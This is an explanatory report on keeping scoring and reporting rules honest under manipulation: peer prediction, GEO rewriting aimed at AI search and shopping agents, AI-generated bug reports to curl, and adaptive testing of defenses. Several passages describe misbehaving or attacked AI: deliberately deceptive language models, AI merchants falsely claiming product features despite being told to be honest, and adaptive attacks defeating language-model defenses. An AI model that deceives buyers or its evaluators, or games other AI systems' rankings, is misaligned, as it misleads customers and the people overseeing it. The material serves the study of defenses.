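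The method relies on people treating their own opinions as evidence about others. People who exaggerate their deductions tend to think the practice is more common than other people do. They therefore expect the average prediction for "yes" to be too low, which makes "yes" a good answer for them. For the same reason, people who don't exaggerate expect "no" to be surprisingly common.

Weaver and Prelec (2013), in *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, tested the method by asking people which names and terms they recognized. A third of the items didn't exist. Some participants also got a bonus for every item they claimed to recognize, 10 cents in the first experiment and 25 cents in the second.

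| Incentive | Fake items claimed, first experiment | Fake items claimed, second experiment | Real items claimed, second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 20% | 24% | 58% |
| Bonus for claims | 42% | 55% | 77% |
| Truth serum | 14% | 13% | 54% |
| Both | 14% | 16% | 56% |

The truth serum canceled almost all of the bonus's effect on fake items. In the first experiment, however, participants saw no scores until the end and had to take the researchers' word that honesty would pay. In the second, they saw their earnings after each item, and those with both incentives claimed fewer fake items as the survey went on. In a third experiment, 27 people received these payments without any explanation. They also claimed fewer fake items over time, but their overall rate of 19% was higher than that of people who had received an explanation.

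The serum rewards sincere answers whether or not they are accurate. When it was used in the second experiment, 54% of participants claimed to recognize "interjunction", an invented grammatical term that they had probably confused with "interjection". The benefits may not carry over to other kinds of survey. A later replication study using rating scales found no significant difference between people paid according to the truth serum and people paid just for taking part.

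### Peer prediction with language models

*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) applied peer prediction to AI systems whose answers are too hard for the available judges to check. A small language model estimates how likely another model's answer is, first without and then with the answer under evaluation. The evaluated answer scores higher the more it raises this estimate.

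Researchers first trained an 8-billion-parameter model to give deceptive answers, then retrained it to prefer answers with high peer prediction scores. This restored most of the lost accuracy, although the model that calculated the scores had only 135 million parameters. It also worked better than asking a 7-billion-parameter model to judge the answers directly. In separate tests, direct judges did worse than random guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked when the deceptive model was more than 100 times larger than the model calculating the scores.

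The main theorems cover a model that deceives alone, and Qiu and colleagues leave collusion largely to future research. Models trained on similar data might also make the same mistakes without colluding, and a shared mistake helps predict other models' answers just as a shared truth does.

### How the guarantees fail

Collusion can defeat both auctions and peer prediction. If the bidder who values an item at 8 agrees to stay out of the second-price auction, the winner pays 5 instead of 8, and the two bidders can share the saving.

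False identities can be even more damaging. Suppose a VCG auction sells two items, and one bidder will pay 10 for the pair but nothing for a single item. A rival who values the pair at only 8 enters under two names and bids 11 for one item under each. Both names win, and neither is charged anything, because removing one wouldn't give the remaining bidders any more value: the other name's bid of 11 would still beat 10. The rival therefore gets both items for free. The median is also vulnerable, since adding six fake ratings of 10 to the original five would raise it from 6 to 10.

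Participants may also have incentives from outside the mechanism. Suppose a seller offers $5 for a good review. Honesty after a bad experience was worth only 7 cents in the peer prediction example, so to outweigh the offer, the site would have to make the differences between its payments about 70 times larger. The highest and lowest payments would then be more than $60 apart. Miller and colleagues show that scaling up the payments can overcome any conflict of interest up to a size the designer chooses, but few review sites could afford this.

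People also have to understand the rule, or at least trust it. Miller and colleagues cite an experiment in which people learned through training and feedback that honesty was their best strategy under this type of scoring. Lehmann (2024) reviews methods for rewarding honesty when nobody can check the answers, and suggests that simple, intuitive ones may be easier to test and use. The median is clearly simpler and more intuitive than a payment based on logarithms.

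### Honest reports of altered behavior

All these rules govern what people report, but many signals record their behavior instead. In the Kenyan experiment, participants who wanted a higher payment sent more texts, and the app counted them correctly. A family that buys 39 books to get into a school can truthfully say that it owns them. Huang and colleagues' regression method protects the labels that people report, but it treats the features as fixed and public, so it doesn't protect against people changing them.

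Unlike making false statements, changing behavior usually takes effort or money even if nobody checks, and a designer can make use of that. In the earlier lottery over cutoffs, applicants had no reason to raise their scores because each extra point took slightly more effort or money than it was worth. If applicants could type their scores into a form unchecked, they would all enter the maximum.

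## How AI tools change the cost of manipulation and of defense

Most defenses work better when faking a signal takes effort or money. AI tools reduce both for many signals, though not for signals such as the age of a bank account. A language model can write a plausible review, job application or bug report for a few cents. One person can use it to run hundreds of accounts that each sound different, or to submit a page, check its rank, revise the wording and repeat this overnight.

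AI tools save designers money too. Designers can have a model read every submission instead of a sample, compare claims with a product's specifications, look for accounts that behave alike, or play the part of participants before a new rule takes effect. But their mistakes do more harm than a manipulator's bad draft, which can be thrown away, because a designer who relies on a bad check may punish someone innocent.

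### Higher manipulability in the recurring model

Suppose AI tools triple *m*, which is every participant's power to shift a signal in the recurring model. Manipulability *k* grows with the square of *m*, so it rises from 1 to 9.

| Designer's choice | Weight | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Best weight before the tools | 0.59 | 0.289 |
| Old weight, after the tools | 0.59 | 1.26 |
| Signal ignored | 0 | 1 |
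| Best weight after the tools | 0.33 | 0.556 |

A designer who adjusts to the tools still has almost twice the old loss. A designer who keeps the old weight would do better to ignore the signal once participants' power grows by a factor of about 2.6. Periodic retraining fails even sooner, because it settles only if *k* is below 4, and *k* reaches 4 when participants' power doubles.

However, *k* measures how much participants differ in their skill at faking a signal, and AI may reduce those differences. Suppose half the participants have a skill of 0 and the rest have a skill of 2, which makes *k* equal to 1. A tool then raises the first group to 5 and the second to 6. Everyone fakes much more, but *k* falls to 0.25, the best weight rises to 0.77 and the designer's loss falls to 0.14. The designer gets more accurate scores, while participants put about nine times as much into manipulation.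 An honest participant who doesn't use the tool gets a score 3.3 standard deviations too low, because the refitted constant subtracts the average inflation from every score.

Differences in skill can also grow before they shrink as a tool spreads. If a tool gives its users a skill of 4 and everyone else has none, *k* is 1.4 when 10% of participants use the tool, 4 when half do, and 0 when all do.

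### Cover letters after ChatGPT

Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied written applications on Freelancer.com, where workers bid for short jobs and attach a proposal. Their data cover about 61,000 small coding jobs and 2.7 million applications from January 2021 to July 2024. They used a language model to grade how well each proposal was tailored to the job post, for example whether it showed that the worker had read the post's details. A proposal almost identical to another by the same worker got no credit for tailoring.

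Before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, workers who spent longer on their proposals wrote better ones and were more likely to do the job well if hired. A proposal one standard deviation better improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as bidding $26 less, when the average bid was $149. From late March 2024, the same improvement was worth only $15. The value of each point on the grading scale fell further, from about $9.20 to $3.30, so employers had cut the weight they gave proposals by almost two thirds. Proposals also stopped predicting who would complete the job successfully. Among proposals written with the site's own AI tool, those that took longer got lower grades, presumably because the fastest workers submitted the tool's draft unchanged.

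The average grade rose from 5.2 to 7.5 out of 18, and the standard deviation rose from 3.0 to 4.6. We would expect this wider spread if only some workers had started using AI. The average number of applications per job more than doubled, from 29 to 63.

Galdin and Silbert argue that proposals were informative mainly because able workers found it easier to put effort into them. If a tool does the work for everyone, employers lose that information, so making everyone equally good at writing doesn't help them in this case. The recurring model instead assumes that a signal shows true quality when nobody manipulates it.

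To estimate the damage, they simulated a market without written proposals, using only data from before ChatGPT. Workers in the top fifth by ability were hired 19% less often, and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often. Able workers tended to charge more, which put them at a disadvantage when employers compared mainly prices. Employers had little other information about ability, since reputation and other visible characteristics explained only about 3% of its variation. But employers as a group were slightly better off, because they paid 5% less in wages. The simulation is an extreme case, as employers in 2024 still gave proposals some weight.

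### Rewriting pages for AI search engines

Website owners have begun to rewrite pages so that AI search engines will cite or recommend them, which is known as generative engine optimization (GEO). The 2023 paper that introduced the term reported gains of up to 40%. According to *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (Martinez, 2026), a survey of 45 studies, the 2023 researchers gave GPT-3.5 the top five Google results for each query and rewrote one of them. Adding quotations raised that page's share of the answer, measured with more weight on text near the beginning, from 19.3% to 27.2%, a relative gain of about 40%. Stuffing the page with keywords lowered the share to 17.7%.

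The rewritten page was always one of the five, so the experiment couldn't test whether rewriting helps a search engine find a page. When one page gained share, others lost it. Adding citations to the page in fifth place raised its share by 115%, but adding them to the page in first place reduced its share by 30%.

Later tests were less encouraging for website owners. *C-SEO Bench* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2025) tested nine rewriting methods in six areas, including retail, video games and news, and measured how much earlier the model cited the rewritten document. Only three of the 54 combinations brought a statistically significant improvement with GPT-4o mini, and none did with Claude 3.5 Haiku. In retail, the best method moved a document up by an average of 0.36 places, whereas putting the original document first in the model's input moved it up by 2.77. Conventional search ranking,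 which uses links and reputation scores, therefore mattered much more than the wording.

Gains from rewriting also shrink when competitors do the same. Puerto and colleagues found that the average gain fell toward zero as all the competing documents adopted a method. In *Beyond the Vacuum* (2026), pages that used a single rewriting method when 80% of competitors were optimizing got a smaller share of the answer than ordinary pages had before anyone optimized. Website owners may still have to rewrite their pages to avoid falling behind.

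Methods that adjust after each result seem much stronger. In *Do GEO Gains Survive the Live Web?*, Kong, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a public website for 80 fictional brands, each with six versions of one product. The versions had the same specifications and almost the same price. One version kept its original text. For each of the other five, a different GEO method rewrote the description and customer reviews. The researchers then gave ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok the links and asked them to rank the six versions.

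Product texts revised by a method called CORE ranked first 66% to 76% of the time, compared with 17% for a random choice. CORE has a language model rank the products, revises the text in response, and repeats. In the final rounds, the researchers also fed it real rankings from ChatGPT. But when they gave the same texts to Claude Sonnet 5.5, CORE's versions came last, with an average rank of 5.6 out of 6. A seller who tunes a page to one model may therefore lose customers who use another.

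This test also didn't measure whether AI search engines would find the pages, because the researchers supplied the links. Martinez's survey, which came out before this test, found no method with a stable, lasting effect on this across platforms. Honest sellers also can't rewrite their customers' reviews.

### What shopping agents respond to

A product's position on the page also affects whether shopping agents choose it. Allouah and colleagues estimated from purchases in their mock shop that moving a product from the bottom row to the top multiplied its odds of selection by 3.4 with Claude Sonnet 4, 2.8 with GPT-4.1 and 1.4 with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Telling the agent to ignore position made no significant difference. A marketplace controls the order of its listings, so it can favor sellers with good records by listing their products higher, regardless of how sellers describe them.

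Sellers' knowledge of an agent can quickly go out of date. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model's preference switched from the bottom row to the top, and products' market shares changed substantially. Such changes make probing less useful, but they can also cause honest sellers to lose sales.

AI sellers may also make false claims without being asked to. Tang and colleagues cite an experiment in which AI merchants were told to beat a rival. The merchants claimed features their products lacked, even when they were also told to be honest.

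Designers can use AI to check claims, but text can be persuasive without containing false ones. Kong and colleagues had an AI verifier compare the numbers in product descriptions with the specifications. It was right in 90.7% of 194 test cases. It flagged 86 of the 400 rewritten descriptions, including all 80 by a method that adds statistics. It therefore flagged at most six of the 80 by CORE, the most successful method, so a penalty for unsupported numbers would hardly have affected CORE.

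Marketplaces can also use AI to simulate how sellers will respond to a new ranking rule, which would cost far less than a field experiment like the one in Kenya. But the results can depend on which model plays the sellers. In Tang and colleagues' simulated market, only one of the five models did serious harm, so a marketplace that tested its rule with any of the other four would have missed the danger.

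### Mass-produced pages and songs

Some manipulators rely on volume more than on persuasive wording. Google began a spam update on August 18, 2026, without announcing any new types of spam policy, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google Begins Rolling Out The August 2026 Spam Update* (2026). Site owners soon claimed that it had hit sites that publish AI-written text automatically. In Search Engine Journal's *Reports Indicate Google's Spam Update Focused On SEO AI Content*, one of them suggests that sites that started with handwritten posts were more likely to survive. The same person mentions a journal that publishes AI-written articles after people check them and had not been penalized so far. Another thinks Google was targeting mass production, whether people or AI wrote the text.

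These accounts are anecdotal, and the update also affected spam that wasn't AI-generated. *The August 2026 Google Spam Update* (2026), by the search consultant Glenn Gabe, includes case studies of thin affiliate sites and malicious activity as well as AI-generated content. Google has not given a false-alarm rate, so nobody outside the company can tell how many honest sites lost their rankings. Google says recovery can take months.

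Music streaming has a similar problem, because services pay royalties for each play. In 2024, US prosecutors charged a North Carolina musician, Michael Smith, with using bots to play hundreds of thousands of AI-generated songs and collecting more than $10 million. By his own estimate, quoted in the indictment, 1,040 accounts could each play about 636 songs a day, or 661,440 plays in total. Spreading these plays over a huge catalog kept any single song from becoming suspiciously popular.

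The French streaming service Deezer reported that fully AI-generated tracks made up 18% of its daily uploads in April 2025 and 34% by November. They accounted for only about 0.5% of plays, and Deezer estimated that up to 70% of those plays were fraudulent. Its researchers have built an AI-music detector that reached 99.8% accuracy in tests, though it did much worse on altered audio. Even with an error rate of 0.2%, Deezer would wrongly label about 200 of the nearly 100,000 daily uploads that are not fully AI-generated.

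### The flood of reports to curl

AI-written security reports have caused trouble for curl, a free data-transfer program that runs on billions of devices. From 2019, its maintainers paid people who found security flaws, and more than 15% of reports described real ones. In 2025, the rate fell below 5%, according to *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026) by Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer. Many of the reports described flaws that AI tools had made up. One cited a function that curl doesn't contain and included fake debugger output.

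Three or four people had to examine each report, and each spent between half an hour and three hours on it. If a report takes 3.5 hours of work in total, finding one real vulnerability takes about 23 hours when 15% of reports are real and 70 hours when 5% are.

Brockmeier (2026), in *Open source security in spite of AI*, reports that the maintainers asked people submitting reports to declare whether they had used AI, which worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting it. They also banned offenders, who could return under new names the next day. HackerOne, the platform that handled the reports, lowers the reputation of people who submit bad ones, but they can avoid this too by opening new accounts. At the end of January 2026, the maintainers stopped paying for reports.

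By spring, the made-up reports had almost disappeared, and better AI tools seem the most likely explanation. The end of payments was probably not the cause, since Stenberg had seen little change in early February. In *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), he wrote that 15% or 16% of reports were again being confirmed as vulnerabilities, while reports were arriving about twice as often as in 2025. Developers of more than two dozen other projects told him they were seeing the same trend.

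Accurate reports can also overwhelm a small team. In *ignore the slop* (2026), Stenberg says that all of the hundreds of reports from recent months involved AI, and that most were correct but far too long. Stenberg's weekly newsletter of October 24, 2026, mentions about ten new reports a day. The maintainers had just decided to handle all but the most serious reports in public, so that outsiders could help. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026), Stenberg describes this decision as part of a survival strategy.

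Code contributions caused much less trouble at first, because about 200 automatic checks run before anyone reviews a proposed change. But by October, AI-assisted changes had become so common that the maintainers limited each contributor to two open proposals at a time.

### Cheap scans and expensive reviews

Maintainers can also use AI to search for flaws. Stenberg said in February 2026 that AI tools had found more than 100 bugs in curl that other methods had missed. In November, a free scanning service from Anthropic sent the project 45 reports of supposed vulnerabilities. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) says that five were real vulnerabilities, 36 were ordinary bugs, three weren't bugs at all, and one was wrong and suggested a fix that would have created the flaw it warned about. The false-alarm rate was therefore 89% for vulnerabilities but 9% for bugs of any kind.

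Sorting through such results can cost far more than producing them. Stenberg (2026), in *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, quotes figures from Contrast Security, which sells tools in this market. An AI scan of a large business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Reviewing them at half an hour each cost $128,000. Each finding therefore cost about 9 cents to produce and $36 to review.

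### Who gains more

AI tools let manipulators make many more attempts, which helps them most when they need only one success, as when a fraudster wants one large loan or a business needs one recommendation in a popular Reddit thread. Suppose a filter stops 99% of attempts. Someone who makes ten attempts by hand has about a 10% chance of getting at least one through, but someone who makes 500 with AI has a chance of over 99%. Manipulators can also share what works. This helps them all if each is trying to get past a fixed threshold, but if they are competing for rank, their gains mostly cancel out, as happened in the GEO experiments.

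Designers can defend more effectively against manipulation that requires volume. A streaming fraudster earns about half a cent per play, so a filter that stops 99% of fake plays removes 99% of the income. The volume also creates patterns, such as hundreds of accounts that play music all day. The service can compare these accounts with all the others, whereas the fraudster sees only his own.

Charging for entry can discourage low-quality submissions even if nobody can recognize them in advance. Suppose curl still paid $500 for a minor flaw and required a $10 deposit, refunded if the report was genuine. Someone whose AI-written report had a 1% chance of being right would lose $4.90 on average, while a researcher with a 15% chance would gain $66.50. Stenberg decided against a fee because international payments and refund disputes would create more work and some people with real findings couldn't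 or wouldn't pay.

Another option is to rely on signals that are still hard to fake. Employers on Freelancer.com could pay several applicants to do a small part of the job, though this costs more than reading proposals. Software marketplaces can run each tool to check what it returns, as Tang and colleagues did. AI makes such tests cheaper, but it doesn't shorten the year needed to check whether a phone cover lasts that long.

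Curl's maintainers are in an especially difficult position because anyone can produce a report in minutes, only a few experts can judge it, and ignoring a real flaw could endanger billions of devices. By contrast, a search engine can discard a doubtful page about phone covers with little harm because it has thousands of others to show.

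## Why defenses weaken once they are known

AI tools speed up a process that was weakening defenses long before language models existed. Suppose a marketplace trains a filter on last year's fake reviews, nearly all of which repeat the same few phrases, and the filter catches 95% of them. Nobody tells sellers about the filter, but those who buy fake reviews see them disappear. A few experiment and find that reworded reviews survive. They have a reason to keep this secret, since the trick is worth most while rivals don't use it, but agencies that write reviews for many sellers soon offer it to all their customers.

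If a filter catches 95% of fake reviews with the original wording but only 5% of reworded ones, it stops 86% of fakes when one in ten is reworded and 14% when nine in ten are. Engineers who rerun the original test will still get 95%, because it contains no reworded fakes.

Björkegren and colleagues collected examples in the 2020 version of their study. In Indonesia, after a census had asked about flat-screen televisions, people underreported owning them by 16% in a follow-up survey. People could infer from the question alone that televisions counted. In Colombia, after local officials learned the eligibility rule for a welfare program, the manipulation amounted to 7% of the national health and social security budget. In Kenya and Tanzania, qualifying for a larger loan was among the top five reasons people gave for saving money in digital accounts. Based on a Google search, more than 50,000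 websites appeared to contain the phrase "hack your credit score".

### A scoring rule has no key

In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs published six principles for military ciphers. One was that a cipher system should cause no trouble if the enemy steals it (Petitcolas, 2023, *Kerckhoffs' Principle*). This became the principle that only a cipher's key needs to stay secret. A key is a short random string. If it leaks, its owners can generate another that works just as well, and the thief can't use the old key to work out the new one.

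*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) sets two conditions for keeping a secret in a machine learning defense. The designer must be able to replace the secret easily, and attackers must not be able to extract it by querying the system. A scoring rule usually meets neither condition. Participants can work it out by comparing their results, and the designer can't replace it at will because its weights reflect which signals predict quality. If borrowers learn that a lender scores credit utilization, for example, the lender can't substitute a randomly chosen fact and expect it to predict repayment equally well.

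Adjusting the weight doesn't help much either. In the recurring model with *k* = 1, the naive rule has a loss of 1 once everyone knows it. If the designer secretly cuts the weight from 1 to 0.8, the loss falls only to 0.68, and participants can discover the new weight the same way they discovered the old one.

*Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense* (2020) describes a defense that transforms each image with a secret key before the classifier processes it. The method is public, but replacing the key means retraining the model. A lottery comes closer to Kerckhoffs's ideal, because a fresh draw for each participant works like a new key. Carlini and colleagues accept keeping the draw secret as long as the odds are public.

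### The break-even point for secrecy

With *k* = 1, keeping the full weight secret gives a loss of *b*², while publishing the best weight, 0.59, gives a loss of 0.289. Secrecy therefore gives a lower loss only while *b*, the fraction of the true weight that participants act on, is below about 0.54.

That figure assumes that everyone has the same belief. Knowledge usually spreads unevenly, and then the advantage disappears much sooner. Suppose half the participants can't fake the signal and the rest have a skill of 2, which again makes *k* equal to 1. If a share *p* of each group knows the full weight and everyone else thinks the signal doesn't count, the loss is

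**2*p* − *p*²**

This passes 0.289 when only about 16% of participants know the rule. The refitted constant can remove inflation that all participants share, but not inflation by the few who know the rule.

Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, accept that hiding a well-built system can make an attacker's work harder, but they object to secrecy as the main protection. In the model, if a designer keeps the weight of 0.59 secret, the loss is 0.168 while participants ignore the signal and rises to 0.289 if the weight leaks. A leak of the full-weight rule raises the loss from 0 to 1. Even with the more cautious weight, secrecy can lead to a greater loss than disclosure, because the loss is 0.52 if participants guess that the weight is 1. With accept-or-reject rules, the price of opacity can be positive for a similar reason.

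### Which defenses need ignorance

| Defense | Does it need ignorance? | What weakens it |
|---|---|---|
| Secret weights or thresholds | Yes | Leaks and shared results |
| Detection of known tricks | Yes | Tricks that are not in the training data |
| Retraining on past cases | Partly | Participants who adapt faster than the designer retrains |
| Lower committed weight | No | Faking that becomes easier than the designer assumed |
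| Published lottery | No | Repeated tries under new names |
| Announced audits | No | Fakes that look honest, and accounts with nothing to lose |
| Strategyproof rule | No | False identities, collusion and outside payments |

Retraining depends only partly on participants' ignorance, because it helps most while they are still responding to the previous rule. The deliberately vague announcements that Hikri and Rosenfeld study also depend partly on ignorance. Participants may know every rule on the published list, but the designer loses the benefit if they find out which one the designer picked.

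Designing a defense for informed participants reduces the harm from disclosure but does not eliminate it. The strategy-robust rules that Björkegren and colleagues tested in Kenya still made larger errors once participants could see them.

### How open defenses wear out

A committed weight is right only for the manipulation costs the designer measured. AI tools can cut those costs suddenly, but a gradual fall does the same damage. If the cost of faking a signal with *k* = 1 falls 20% each year, then during the fifth year the old weight of 0.59 becomes worse than ignoring the signal. This can happen without anyone learning anything new about the rule, which participants knew from the start.

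How well lotteries and strategyproof rules work depends on the price of a new identity. In the earlier lottery over cutoffs, an applicant with a score of 4.5 had a 20% chance of acceptance. Acceptance was worth 1, so another try is worth 0.2. The applicant will stop after one draw if a new identity costs 0.3, but if the price falls to 0.05, the applicant will keep trying until accepted, which takes five draws on average.

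Protecting one signal also shifts effort to others. During the COVID-19 pandemic, many American colleges stopped requiring standardized test scores. *Robust Strategic Classification under Decision-Dependent Cost Uncertainty* (Alhanouti, Bayraksan and Naghizadeh, 2026) cites reports that demand and prices for test coaching then fell, while families spent more on essay coaching and extracurricular activities. If a college had measured what it costs applicants to improve each part of an application, acting on those measurements would have changed the costs.

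### When this year's rule changes next year's costs

Alhanouti and colleagues build this effect into the choice of rule. In their model, a college knows what it costs this year's applicants to alter their test scores and activities. Its weights influence next year's costs, but it can predict only a range for them. It therefore solves

**min over this year's rule of [this year's loss + max over next year's possible costs of (min over next year's rule of next year's loss)]**

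The college prepares for the worst costs its decision could lead to, knowing that it can choose a new rule once it sees the actual costs. The researchers compared this method with one that ignores the decision's effect on future costs, testing both on 25 samples of 100 applicants in each year. They simulated the applicants from real distributions of SAT scores and extracurricular activities.

| Per 100 applicants | Anticipates future costs | Ignores future costs |
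|---|---|---|
| Errors, first year | 26.8 | 25.9 |
| Errors, second year | 7.4 | 23.7 |
| Manipulated applications, first year | 37.0 | 33.8 |
| Manipulated applications, second year | 2.5 | 18.3 |

Looking ahead added about one error in the first year and prevented 16 in the second. Over both years, it reduced errors from 49.7 to 34.2 and manipulated applications from 52.2 to 39.5. It did this partly by choosing first-year weights that made faking harder in the second year.

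The improvement also made admission harder for some qualified applicants. In the first year, 23.5 of them had to alter their applications to get in, compared with 9.1 under the other method. Fewer unqualified applicants did so, 13.4 compared with 24.6.

The size of the benefit depends on how a rule affects later costs, and the researchers specified that relationship themselves. In their simulation, giving a signal more weight could make it cheaper to fake the following year. The reports about test coaching suggest the opposite, since coaching prices fell when test scores lost weight. Both effects are plausible. A heavily weighted signal attracts more coaches, who may improve their methods, but it also attracts more customers, who may push up prices. A real college would need several years of data to tell which effect is stronger.

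### What adaptive tests have found

Researchers who study image classifiers have the longest record of testing defenses against people who know how those defenses work. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) define an adaptive attack as one built with knowledge of a defense after its designer has fully specified it. They examined nine defenses from the 2018 ICLR conference whose papers all claimed robustness against attackers with full access to the model.

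Seven of the nine defenses disrupted the calculation that attackers use to find which pixel changes will increase the classifier's error, but the images that would fool the classifier still existed. Athalye and colleagues found other ways to make the calculation and defeated six of the seven defenses completely and the other partially. The designers of one randomized defense had dismissed a stronger attack as computationally "impossible", but Athalye and colleagues reduced the defense's accuracy under attack from 32.8% to 0%.

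The two defenses that held up both used forms of adversarial training. But combining adversarial training with another defense could leave a model less robust than adversarial training alone. One combination reportedly kept 80% accuracy under attack, but the new attack cut this to 30%, below the 47% for adversarial training alone. The designers had trained the combined model against a weak attack, so it hadn't learned to resist a strong one.

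Designers responded by testing more carefully. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that the share of defenses that designers had tested against attacks tailored to them rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Yet when Tramèr and colleagues attacked 13 recent defenses, they got past every one and reduced most to the accuracy of an undefended model. Many designers had reused attacks tailored to earlier defenses. The successful attacks were generally simpler than those the designers had tried and required no new techniques. The 13 defenses weren't a random sample, because the researchers chose them to illustrate different strategies.

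Progress since then has been limited. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) reports that adversarial training still withstands adaptive tests, but that no defense satisfactorily combines practical robustness, provable guarantees and scalability. For language models, *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) found that adaptive attackers got past all 12 defenses it examined, mostly with success rates above 90%. Most of the original tests of these defenses had reported rates near zero.

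Some defenses may still be useful against manipulators despite these results. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (2026) points out that an attack can count as a success if it breaks one version of one model under favorable conditions, whereas a defense has to work across many models and attacks. Security researchers also tend to assume that the attacker has generous resources. Athalye and colleagues, for example, argue that slowing an attack from one second to ten doesn't make a defense more robust.

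For a scoring rule, the cost of an attack matters more, because sellers and spammers stop when manipulation costs more than it brings in. In the recurring model, a defense that doubles the cost of faking a signal lowers *k* from 1 to 0.25 and the loss under the best published rule from 0.29 to 0.14. A test that recorded only whether anyone could still fake the signal would miss this improvement.

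### How to test a defense fairly

A fair test starts with a claim that it could disprove. For example, a lender might claim that its average error will stay below a certain level for six months if applicants know the weights and can each spend up to $50 on manipulation. The lender also has to decide what counts as manipulation. Reporting a false income clearly does, but a friendly comment that somebody may have paid for is harder to classify.

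Testers need to know the full rule a defense uses. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), Google DeepMind explains that attackers who don't adapt provide a useful baseline, but a well-resourced attacker who knows the defense will look for ways around it. Testing on ordinary traffic can easily miss rare failures. Carlini and colleagues calculate that a million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of exposing a failure that happens once in a billion cases, though an attacker might search for that case deliberately. To find out how much of the protection comes from secrecy, the designer can withhold the rule from a randomly chosen group of testers and compare their results with those of the testers who know it.

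Testers also need a reason to try hard. In the Kenyan experiment, the average weekly payout was similar to a typical digital loan there at the time, about $4.80. Companies can also offer bounties for loopholes, but someone who could take $30,000 from a lender in a day has little reason to report the method for $500. Hall and colleagues describe the usual compromise on publication, in which researchers report a weakness privately, then publish it after the company has had time to fix it.

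A test of a defense should run for several rounds, with testers free to share tricks, open new accounts and switch to other signals. If the designer changes the defense in response, the testers have to attack the new version, because their earlier attacks were tailored to the old one. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) recommends measuring detection rates, cumulative harm and long-term usefulness as attackers adapt, instead of relying on a fixed set of examples. The results should also include how often the defense wrongly rejects honest participants and what expenses they bear, since a designer can stop most manipulation by rejecting nearly everyone.

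The length of the test can decide which defense looks better. Suppose participants start out believing that a secret signal has no weight, and their estimate rises steadily to the true weight of 1 over ten months. With *k* = 1, the average losses are:

| Length of test | Secret rule, full weight | Published rule, weight 0.59 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.03 | 0.29 |
| 6 months | 0.12 | 0.29 |
| 12 months | 0.44 | 0.29 |

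A designer who stopped after six months would choose the secret rule, even though its monthly loss had reached 0.36 by then. Reporting each month's loss as well as the average would show the trend.
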